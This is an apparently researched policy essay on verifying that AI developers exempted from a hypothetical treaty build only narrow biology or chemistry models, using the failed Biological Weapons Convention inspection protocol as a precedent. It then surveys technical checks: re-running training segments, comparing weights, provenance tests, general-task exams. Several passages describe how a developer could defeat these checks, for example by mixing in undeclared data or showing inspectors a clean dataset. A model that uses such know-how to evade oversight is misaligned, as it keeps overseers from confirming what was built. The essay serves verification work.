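Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch violators. In the United States alone, thousands or even tens of thousands of sites were potentially relevant, and the set kept changing. Governments could declare only some of them, selected almost arbitrarily, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments had to declare 10% of relevant sites and inspectors visited 5% of the declared sites each year. A violator at a randomly chosen relevant site would then face a 0.5% chance of a visit each year, and one who deliberately used an undeclared site would face none.

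He added that most visits would go to the countries with the most biological activity, which he considered the least likely to break the rules. He thought a transparency visit would have almost no chance of finding anything useful, even at a guilty site. Lisa Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that industry groups also considered such visits useless for enforcement, because a violator would have enough notice to clean up.

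Mahley also thought the chemical regime was a poor model, because relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. An undeclared plant of this kind is therefore suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. AI resembles chemistry at the scale of Eli Lilly's 1,016-chip cluster, which few organisations own and which is hard to buy unnoticed, but it looks much more like biology at the scale of two or three servers.

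The second objection was that inspections could expose trade secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how it produces more cheaply than its rivals. A visitor might work out either by walking through the building. Congress had also warned in a 1999 law that a single strain of bacteria could represent much of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions.

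The third was harm to reputation. The protocol would have given a company the right to cover its equipment or keep a room closed, but a competitor or a hostile government could have presented this as a sign of guilt. The company could then have cleared its name only by revealing what it wanted to protect, and by then it might already have lost business.

Mahley could consistently claim that inspectors would see both too much and too little, because what visitors would easily notice in a vaccine plant, such as its capacity and layout, can be commercially sensitive but is poor evidence of a weapons programme. In an AI laboratory, the secrets and the evidence overlap much more. A drug company's training data may be its most valuable secret, and it is also some of the best evidence of whether its model is narrow. Inspectors with access to that data would learn more about compliance than they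 would in a vaccine plant, but the company would have more to lose.

### What the drug industry would accept

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's association, supported some kinds of inspection. In August 2000, members of its committee wrote a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that wanted a strong protocol. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), whose writers included managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome, reported that both groups supported yearly declarations and challenge investigations.

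FAS and PhRMA disagreed about visits to companies that nobody had accused of anything. FAS considered these visits essential, while PhRMA did not think they were worth the risk to confidential information and companies' reputations. PhRMA also feared expensive new regulations and wanted the rules to presume companies innocent.

An AI treaty that followed PhRMA's preferences would allow challenge inspections but not spot inspections. That would be bad for the treaty body, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

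### Managed access and the supporters' other replies

In a 1996 paper that Pearson quotes, the European Union, which supported the protocol, conceded that a visit was unlikely to find concrete evidence of weapons. But it argued that the possibility of a visit would make it riskier for a violator to use a lawful business as cover. It expected violators to prefer working at declared sites, because a lawful business makes it easier to get equipment, materials and skilled staff. Inspectors might also notice that employees gave conflicting accounts of the same equipment, which would justify further questions.

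This argument is probably stronger for large AI models than it was for biology. A drug company with 500 chips has a lawful reason to own them and pay for the electricity. If spot inspections drove a secret project out of its declared premises, the company would have to find hundreds of chips elsewhere, and the seller or cloud provider would have a record. The argument is much weaker for a small fine-tuning run on a few chips, because declared premises offer much less of an advantage.

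Pearson responded to the concern about companies' reputations by arguing that being chosen at random for a visit does not imply wrongdoing. This helps only if visits are common enough for outsiders to see them as normal. The OPCW carries out 200 industry inspections a year, which is probably enough.

The main protection for trade secrets was managed access, under rules that the negotiators took almost unchanged from the Chemical Weapons Convention. As Klotz and colleagues describe it, the inspectors and the host government first negotiate what the inspectors will do and which places they will see. The host can take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidential information. If it refuses a request, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. For example, a company might hide the recipe for a vaccine but show purchase records for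 the raw materials, with the prices blacked out.

PhRMA and FAS agreed that American law should leave these decisions to the managers of a private site, who know what is secret and which alternative might satisfy the inspectors. They also wanted inspectors to sign confidentiality agreements, and companies to approve the declarations about their own sites and comment on proposed inspectors.

The weakness is that a violator would have the same rights as an honest company. The only limit on those rights is the duty to offer an alternative, and people can disagree about what counts as a reasonable effort. Mahley admitted that some conditions the United States needed for constitutional reasons could in theory be abused, but he expected any abuse to be obvious to an objective observer. That fits poorly with his fear that honest companies would fall under suspicion for protecting their secrets,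 because they have less to worry about if observers can tell abuse from legitimate caution.

Supporters of the protocol criticised the US rejection. The Arms Control Association had warned before the decision that rejection would be "a stunning mistake", citing the US defence secretary's estimate that 13 countries were seeking biological weapons. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called it a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

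### The trial visits

Governments had meanwhile tested the idea. They reported on at least ten trial visits between 1996 and 2000, half of them at sites that made or studied drugs, vaccines or other biological products:

- Australia inspected a commercial biotechnology company.
- British and Brazilian experts visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo, which makes vaccines and antivenoms.
- A British team went to a drug research site, the subject of the United Kingdom's *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998).
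- The Nordic countries chose a factory, as described in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden's *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998).
- Swiss officials tried a vaccine plant, the subject of Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999).

Canada held a practice visit at a defence research establishment, and Spain's *Report on a trial transparency visit to a biological defensive facility* (2000) covers another military site. Austria hosted an international team for two days in August 1998 (Austria, 1998). Germany reported on two more visits in 1999, according to a list of working papers from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

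The Australian team wanted to know whether it could verify a declaration without disrupting the company's work. It selected production records at random, examined them under managed access, and was satisfied that such an inspection would not disrupt production or put confidential information at risk. The visitors to the Instituto Butantan quickly came to understand the site much better, without harming commercial interests. They concluded that a visit could correct errors in a declaration and provide information that even a very detailed declaration would lack. In the Canadian exercise, comparing different records proved to be the best way to clear up apparent discrepancies.

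The trials are decent evidence against the claim that any useful visit must expose trade secrets, but weaker evidence that visits catch violators. The hosts cooperated and presumably had nothing to hide, so the trials could not measure how often inspectors would see through a false story. The Australian team concluded that routine inspections would create a substantial risk of discovery, but this was its judgement, not a measured detection rate. The governments that ran the trials also generally favoured visits.

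The United States could have settled some of this with its own trial inspections. The 1999 law containing the warning about stolen bacteria also required the government to test inspections at companies, government sites and universities. According to CSIS, neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had run these tests by 2004.

The industry experts who worked with CSIS therefore designed the trials themselves. Inspectors would spend five days at a site, first touring it and examining its collection of bacterial strains, then reading documents, interviewing staff and comparing the results. The company could black out confidential details that had no bearing on the convention. The experts counted sixteen similarities with inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found their trials would be more burdensome in only two respects, the size of the delegation and possibly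 the length of the visit.

They expected development sites to be harder to inspect than factories. A factory repeats the same process, so a departure from it stands out, whereas a development laboratory's work changes constantly. Most exempted AI developers would be more like the laboratory. An inspector who finds an unexplained training run at an AI developer may have found a violation or just a failed experiment.

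### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Members of the convention made little formal progress on verification for two decades after the American rejection. Some experimented with voluntary visits, which Germany, Morocco and Georgia hosted between 2016 and 2018. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) introduces the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification.

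Progress has been slow. During the 2025 talks, a few delegations insisted that any later decisions should also require consensus. CBW Events recalled that the same requirement had ended the earlier negotiations, even though several states wanted to continue without the United States. The February 2026 session made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

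By the end of the August session, 93.5% of the group's draft report was highlighted green, for agreed text, or yellow. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) notes that the highlighted text included almost all the points on what future talks about verification might cover. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that the whole process might implode without an agreement.

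The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the UN Secretary-General urged the delegates to agree so that a conference in 2027 could adopt the report. An agreement would settle only how to continue discussing verification. Inspections of drug companies would still require another negotiation, more than 25 years after the first one failed.

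### Access rules for training data and weights

An AI treaty would have some leverage over these companies that the protocol lacked. Drug makers could lawfully produce vaccines with or without the protocol, so the visits would only have burdened them. They accept FDA inspections because they can't sell drugs in the United States without the agency's approval. An exemption from an AI treaty would work more like that approval, because a company that refused inspectors could lose its permission to train models. The industry would still have a strong reason to lobby for weak access rules before governments signed the treaty.

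An exempted AI developer would also have more to protect than a drug company. To copy a vaccine, a competitor needs the right strain, suitable equipment and people who can run the process, and an inspector could take only the strain. AI weights are just as portable, and anyone who obtained them could run the model the same day on a suitable server.

The CSIS experts proposed restricting samples to reduce the risk to companies' strains. On a routine factory visit, inspectors would automatically receive only a sample of the final product. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let inspectors query the finished model while its weights stayed on the company's own machine.

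Letting inspectors review data under supervision but not remove it, as in the MIRI draft, protects a company's files better than its knowledge. An inspector who reads that a company trained its model on failed trials of a certain type of drug has learned something valuable without copying anything.

Managed access could reduce what the inspector has to read. The Australian team's random selection of records would work well for training data, because a treaty body mostly needs to know how much general text the data contains. Suppose that a company has as many training records as ether0's developers, 640,730, and that inspectors choose 300 of them at random. If 1% of the records were general text, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

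0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If the sample contained no general text, the inspectors could be about 95% confident that such text makes up less than 1% of the records, and the company would have exposed less than 0.05% of its data. The company could also mask the names of its molecules, since an inspector can recognise a chemistry problem without them. The inspectors would have to weight the sampling by document length, because a few very long documents could contain much of the text.

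Harack and colleagues would go further and keep human inspectors away from the most sensitive material. They describe a "transparency-security tradeoff": the openness that proves compliance also makes a state less secure. They propose combining special verification hardware in data centres with a separate centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse data without revealing it. For a drug company, a program in that centre might measure the share of general text and release only the percentage. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

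Supervised review and random samples could start much sooner, and a small laboratory could probably manage both. A mutually checked centre would protect secrets better, but a company would have to trust it with data that it may never have allowed out of its building. Under any of these rules, the company could present a clean dataset that it had not used for training, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that the finished model was trained on the data they examined.

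## Testing the model itself: experiments on training data, weights and behaviour

To check a company's account of its model, inspectors could retrace part of the training, compare the model's weights with those of known general models, or test the model on general tasks. Researchers have tried versions of all three, mostly on language models and for purposes other than treaty verification.

### Re-running parts of the training

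Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to show which data it had used. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, made up of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The check has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every item of data and combines the hashes with a random number into a single seed. A public program turns the seed into the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
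2. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, as most large projects do anyway.
3. The verifier receives the transcript, recalculates the seed, and confirms that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
4. The verifier tests the checkpoints on a small sample of the data and measures how far the weights moved from each checkpoint to the next.
5. For a few segments (the stretches between two checkpoints), the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

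The seed prevents a developer from training on one dataset and then searching for an innocuous one that would lead to the same weights, because changing a single bit of the data would change the seed and reshuffle everything. The fourth step uses an effect that Choi and colleagues found in their experiments. A model predicts the examples it has just trained on unusually well, but this advantage soon fades. If the declared data is genuine, the advantage peaks at the right checkpoint.

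They tried the protocol on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18 segments. To simulate cheating, they added undeclared data to one segment, either 50% more web text or 5% computer code (about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the run). The code is closer to what a treaty body would look for, which is a little foreign material in an otherwise proper dataset. Sampling the declared data detected neither addition, because a verifier cannot test for examples it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in the affected segment, and re-running that segment exposed the difference.

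Sampling worked better against padding, where a developer declares data it never used, as a company might do with protein data. It could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. However, Choi and colleagues don't claim that the protocol is secure, and it could still miss small additions of data.

With samples of 1% of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Re-running any of the 18 training segments would add 5.6% per segment. If a company had mixed general text into half of the segments, re-running four at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those and would take 22% of the training compute. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 18 would reduce the compute for re-running four segments to 4%, with a 94% chance of including an affected one. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the 100 files would take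 up 5.4 terabytes, or several times that with the extra numbers that training programs keep for each weight. At the prices the MIRI drafters used, the whole check would cost about $500 for a run of 10^22 FLOP and $53,000 for one of 10^24.

These experiments were very small. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, whereas TxGemma's fine-tuning took about 1,700 times as much. Choi and colleagues also tested language models with up to a billion parameters, where the memory effect was stronger, but they did not test any biology models.

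Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle. The model generates its own attempts at a problem, and the training program reinforces the successful ones. Much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the developer can't commit to it in advance, and the 2023 protocol does not apply. Narayanan and colleagues trained the chemistry model ether0 this way, and the final stage alone ran on 384 H100s for four days.

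A transcript for a fine-tuned model such as TxGemma would begin with the weights of its base model, Gemma-2. The verifier could check the hash of those weights against Google's published file. The transcript would show what Google added for drug development, but not what text Gemma-2 was trained on.

### Work on training data since 2023

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a related problem as unsolved: how to show that a developer did not use a given dataset. An exempted developer would have to show this about general text. A complete and genuine training transcript does so indirectly, because it accounts for all the training data. A model that predates the treaty would usually have no such transcript.

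In 2025, Baker and colleagues included partial re-running in one of their six layers of verification. They still consider detecting data and code designed to defeat a re-run an open problem. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, lists compliance with agreed training code and data among the claims such tools could check. Amodo is still asking companies and governments which claims matter most.

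Confidentiality also remains difficult, because the protocol gives the verifier the developer's data, code and weights. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some events, but Choi and colleagues judged cryptographic proofs of a whole training run impractically slow. They suggested that the developer could instead give the verifier only hashes and supply the matching files on a secure cluster that both sides trust. A drug company would probably find this easier to accept.

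### Vocabulary and input format

Looking for signs that a model was built from a general-purpose one is much faster than re-running its training. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model's vocabulary limits what it can take in. ESM-2's vocabulary consists essentially of amino acids, so the model cannot score a change in a DNA sequence or read a contract.

Two models of human cells, Geneformer and C2S-Scale, show how much this can reveal. Both receive a cell as a list of its genes, ranked by how active they are. Geneformer's tokens are genes, so it cannot read English. C2S-Scale receives the list as text, along with an English instruction, such as to name the cell type. Its developers at Yale and Google made it by fine-tuning Gemma-2 on data from more than 57 million human and mouse cells, according to van Dijk Lab's *C2S Scale Gemma 2 27B*. It can answer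 with a label, a list of genes or a summary in plain language. A declaration that gave only the field and the type of data could look the same for both models.

C2S-Scale's developers wanted it to use language. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* presents plain-English answers as a way to make accessible an analysis that normally requires specialised tools. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that the model suggested a new hypothesis about cancer cells, which experiments in living cells then confirmed. A strict rule on which models developers may build on would have excluded C2S-Scale.

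ether0 has an equally visible origin. Narayanan and colleagues added four tokens to the vocabulary of its parent, Mistral-Small-24B, to mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end. An inspector who compared the two vocabularies would find that ether0's contained all of Mistral's.

| Model | What it takes in | Vocabulary | General-purpose parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 | proteins | 33 tokens | none |
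| Geneformer | ranked genes | genes | none |
| Evo 2 | DNA | single bytes | none |
| C2S-Scale | English and gene names | Gemma-2's, about 256,000 tokens | Gemma-2 |
| ether0 | English and chemical formulas | Mistral's plus four tokens | Mistral-Small-24B |

An inspector can also draw the wrong conclusion from a model's vocabulary. Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, uses bytes as tokens. Computers also store text as bytes, so its vocabulary could represent English. A developer can adopt a published vocabulary for convenience but train the model from scratch, so a vocabulary that matches another model's is a reason to compare the two models' weights, not proof that one was built from the other.

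Inspectors would also have to examine more than the biology model. Cai and colleagues describe systems in which a biology model passes its output directly to a language model, and AI agents that use biology models as tools. An inspector who examined only the biology model in such a system would find no general capabilities.

### Comparing weights with known models

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from the same weights. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of hidden units, whose order depends on the random starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order, so the 500th unit of a fine-tuned model still resembles the 500th unit of its parent. In an unrelated model, the most similar unit could be in any position. One test pairs up the most similar units and calculates how likely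 their positions would be to match this closely by chance.

One test compared 21 models that shared the architecture of Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than ten times as many as TxGemma's fine-tuning used. A second version of the test works across different architectures and can show which layers one model took from another.

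The treaty body could make false alarms very rare. Comparing 1,000 domain models with 100 general ones takes 100,000 comparisons. If it flagged every match that had a one in 1,000 chance or less of being a coincidence, it would wrongly flag about 100 pairs. With a limit of one in ten million, it would expect a false alarm in only 1% of such sets of comparisons. The stricter limit should still miss few related pairs, because those in the experiment had extremely small probabilities of matching by chance.

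This requires the parent model's weights. Google and Mistral have published theirs, but the joint project would have to make its own models available for comparison, preferably in a secure facility.

The test also cannot detect distillation, because Zhu and colleagues count a model trained on another model's output as independent. For example, before the reinforcement learning, ether0's developers trained it on 14,021 worked answers that they had produced with the help of DeepSeek-R1, and they later used Google's Gemini to rephrase questions. Comparing weights would reveal ether0's link to Mistral, but not to DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini.

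If the company lets inspectors use a model but not read its weights, the inspectors can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent, the model it may have been derived from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models the same random prompts and counted how often both chose the same next token. They treated one model as derived from the other if the two agreed significantly more often than unrelated models did. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the method found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct. It worked less well after heavy fine-tuning. In the formula for spot inspections, these detection rates would make q about 0.8 to 0.9 for an undeclared parent.

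A smaller share of positive results would probably be correct under a treaty, because undeclared parents should be rare. If ten of 1,000 models had undeclared parents, and a test found 85% of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, only 30% of the flagged models would have undeclared parents.

### General tasks and the pass mark

Inspectors can use evidence that a model was derived from a general-purpose one to choose which models to examine more closely, but that evidence should not decide the outcome. The chemistry model ether0, for example, was derived from a general-purpose model, but Narayanan and colleagues report that its chemistry training removed its general ability to chat and follow instructions, so it may still be narrow in practice.

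The most direct test is to give the model tasks outside its field, such as summarising a contract, writing a program and answering questions about history. This approach is consistent with the EU's legal definition of generality. Inspectors should leave out neighbouring subjects, because a drug-development model may legitimately need knowledge of medicine and some mathematics.

Random error would cause few problems. The table shows what would happen with 500 randomly chosen questions if each model's published score matched its true ability. The questions come from MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Google's researchers gave to TxGemma.

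| Pass mark (a higher score fails) | A model that only guesses fails | TxGemma-Predict passes | TxGemma-Chat passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | about 0.5% of the time | almost never | almost never |
| 40% | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 50% | almost never | about 5% of the time | almost never |
| 60% | almost never | almost always | almost never |

A threshold of 40% would reliably separate TxGemma-Predict from a model that only guesses. But whether TxGemma-Predict should fail is a policy question. If the treaty permits such models, that threshold would produce a false alarm every time.

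The treaty could instead set the limit at the score of general models that anyone can already download. Gemma-2 scores about 75%, so a drug company's assistant with a lower score adds little to the general ability available for free. Both versions of TxGemma would pass, and few genuine science assistants would fail. However, an exempted developer could openly build a chatbot up to that level. This would be acceptable if the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but not if it is meant to keep all general-purpose development inside the joint project.

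Inspectors should set open tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, and include a few worked examples for models like TxGemma-Predict that have trouble with unfamiliar prompts. A model may score below its actual ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of narrowness than a high score is of general ability.

### A DNA model that learns from examples

This test would not work on ESM-2 or Evo 2, because their developers never trained them on English. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave the DNA model Evo 2 and the language model Qwen3 the same tasks. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. They wrote the bits as DNA letters for Evo 2 and as randomly chosen digits for Qwen3.

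Each prompt contained 1 to 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string for the model to apply it to. The models received no further training, so they had to infer the rule from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and most earlier evidence for it came from models trained on human language.

Accuracy rose roughly steadily with each doubling of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got more than 40% of the answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model tested got nearly 35%. The largest Evo 2 and Qwen3 models tested had used similar amounts of compute, 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP and about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. Both did better than a method that always gave the most common answer in the prompt. The largest Evo 2 model flipped every bit correctly in five of eight trials, while Qwen3 never did.

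This does not make Evo 2 more general than Qwen3. The format was deliberately unfamiliar, and Qwen3's results improved enormously whenever the prompts used ordinary zeros and ones, because its training data included similar exercises. Evo 2 may also have had an advantage with long strings of a few repeated symbols, which resemble DNA. Breslow and colleagues regard their result as proof that Evo 2 has the ability, not as a ranking of the two models. All 100 tasks involved eight-bit strings, and none required knowledge of the world. The study gives no evidence that Evo 2 could write software or summarise a contract.

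The study undermines the assumption that a model trained on data from one field can do only that field's tasks. Evo 2 inferred rules about bits without being trained to. A treaty body should be careful with abstract puzzles. They are convenient for testing DNA models because they need no English, but a test made up of them would have rated Evo 2 as more general than a language model. Practical tasks in language and code are a better guide to the abilities that the treaty would restrict.

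### Abilities that remain after data is removed

A developer might argue that its model cannot have a certain ability because the training data contained nothing relevant. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested such an argument using BioRiskEval, a set of tests for hazardous biological abilities. The developers of Evo 2, a bio-foundation model, had removed a category of hazardous data before training. Wei and colleagues found that this did not guarantee that the related ability was absent. Further training could restore some of it, and the model's internal calculations contained relevant information even without further training.

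Wei, Siegel and Henderson ran these tests on only one version of Evo 2, and the abilities they found were modest. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, they consider these abilities too unreliable for easy misuse today and still recommend removing hazardous data as a first step.

The finding probably applies only partly to general abilities. Evo 2's training data still included material related to what its developers had removed, which may explain why the model could partly make up for the gap. A model trained only on protein sequences would have no related material from which to learn law. A science assistant would be more like Evo 2 if its developer had removed law and history from a large collection of text, because related facts would remain in the rest. Inspectors could briefly fine-tune a copy of such a model on ordinary text and repeat the general tasks. If its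 score rose sharply, the model had probably kept more general ability than the first test showed.

### How often a test of narrowness would be wrong

No published study appears to have measured the error rates of a complete test of narrowness. The treaty body could estimate the false-alarm rate by testing models that everyone agrees are narrow. Epoch AI's census includes about 275 biology models with published weights. If all of them were narrow and all passed, the treaty body could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1.1%, by the same arithmetic as for a random sample of training records. There could still be about 11 false alarms among 1,000 honest developers. Showing that the rate was below 0.5% would take about 600 narrow models, all passing. Models with published weights may also differ from those that companies keep private.

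Missed violations are harder to measure, because nobody has a collection of real violators' models. The treaty body could commission models with known amounts of general training and count how many passed, but real violators' models might behave differently.

Because the error rates are so uncertain, the treaty body should question a developer whose model fails a test before imposing any penalty. MIRI suggests requiring companies to make a safety case before they deploy an AI system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use is safe. Airlines and makers of medical devices already prepare them. A developer whose model failed the test on general tasks could make a similar case that the model was narrow, using its training transcript as evidence.

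### What inspectors could do first

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by these names, an inspector's tests on general tasks and comparisons of weights would count as oversight. The training transcript is closest to a proof, and the trusted cluster for re-running it would be infrastructure. Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity.

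Oversight needs the least new technology. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof devices. Auditors could not work that closely with a thousand small developers, but a short visit would be enough for the simpler tests. In 24 hours, an inspector could read a model's vocabulary, compare its weights with those of the best-known public models and give it 500 questions, all on the developer's own machines.

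Re-running the training would take longer. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends audit trails that are hard to falsify. A small laboratory could start with hashes of its data and checkpoints. If the treaty body had received the hashes during training, the inspector could leave with a list of the matching files and request re-runs only for models that had raised doubts.
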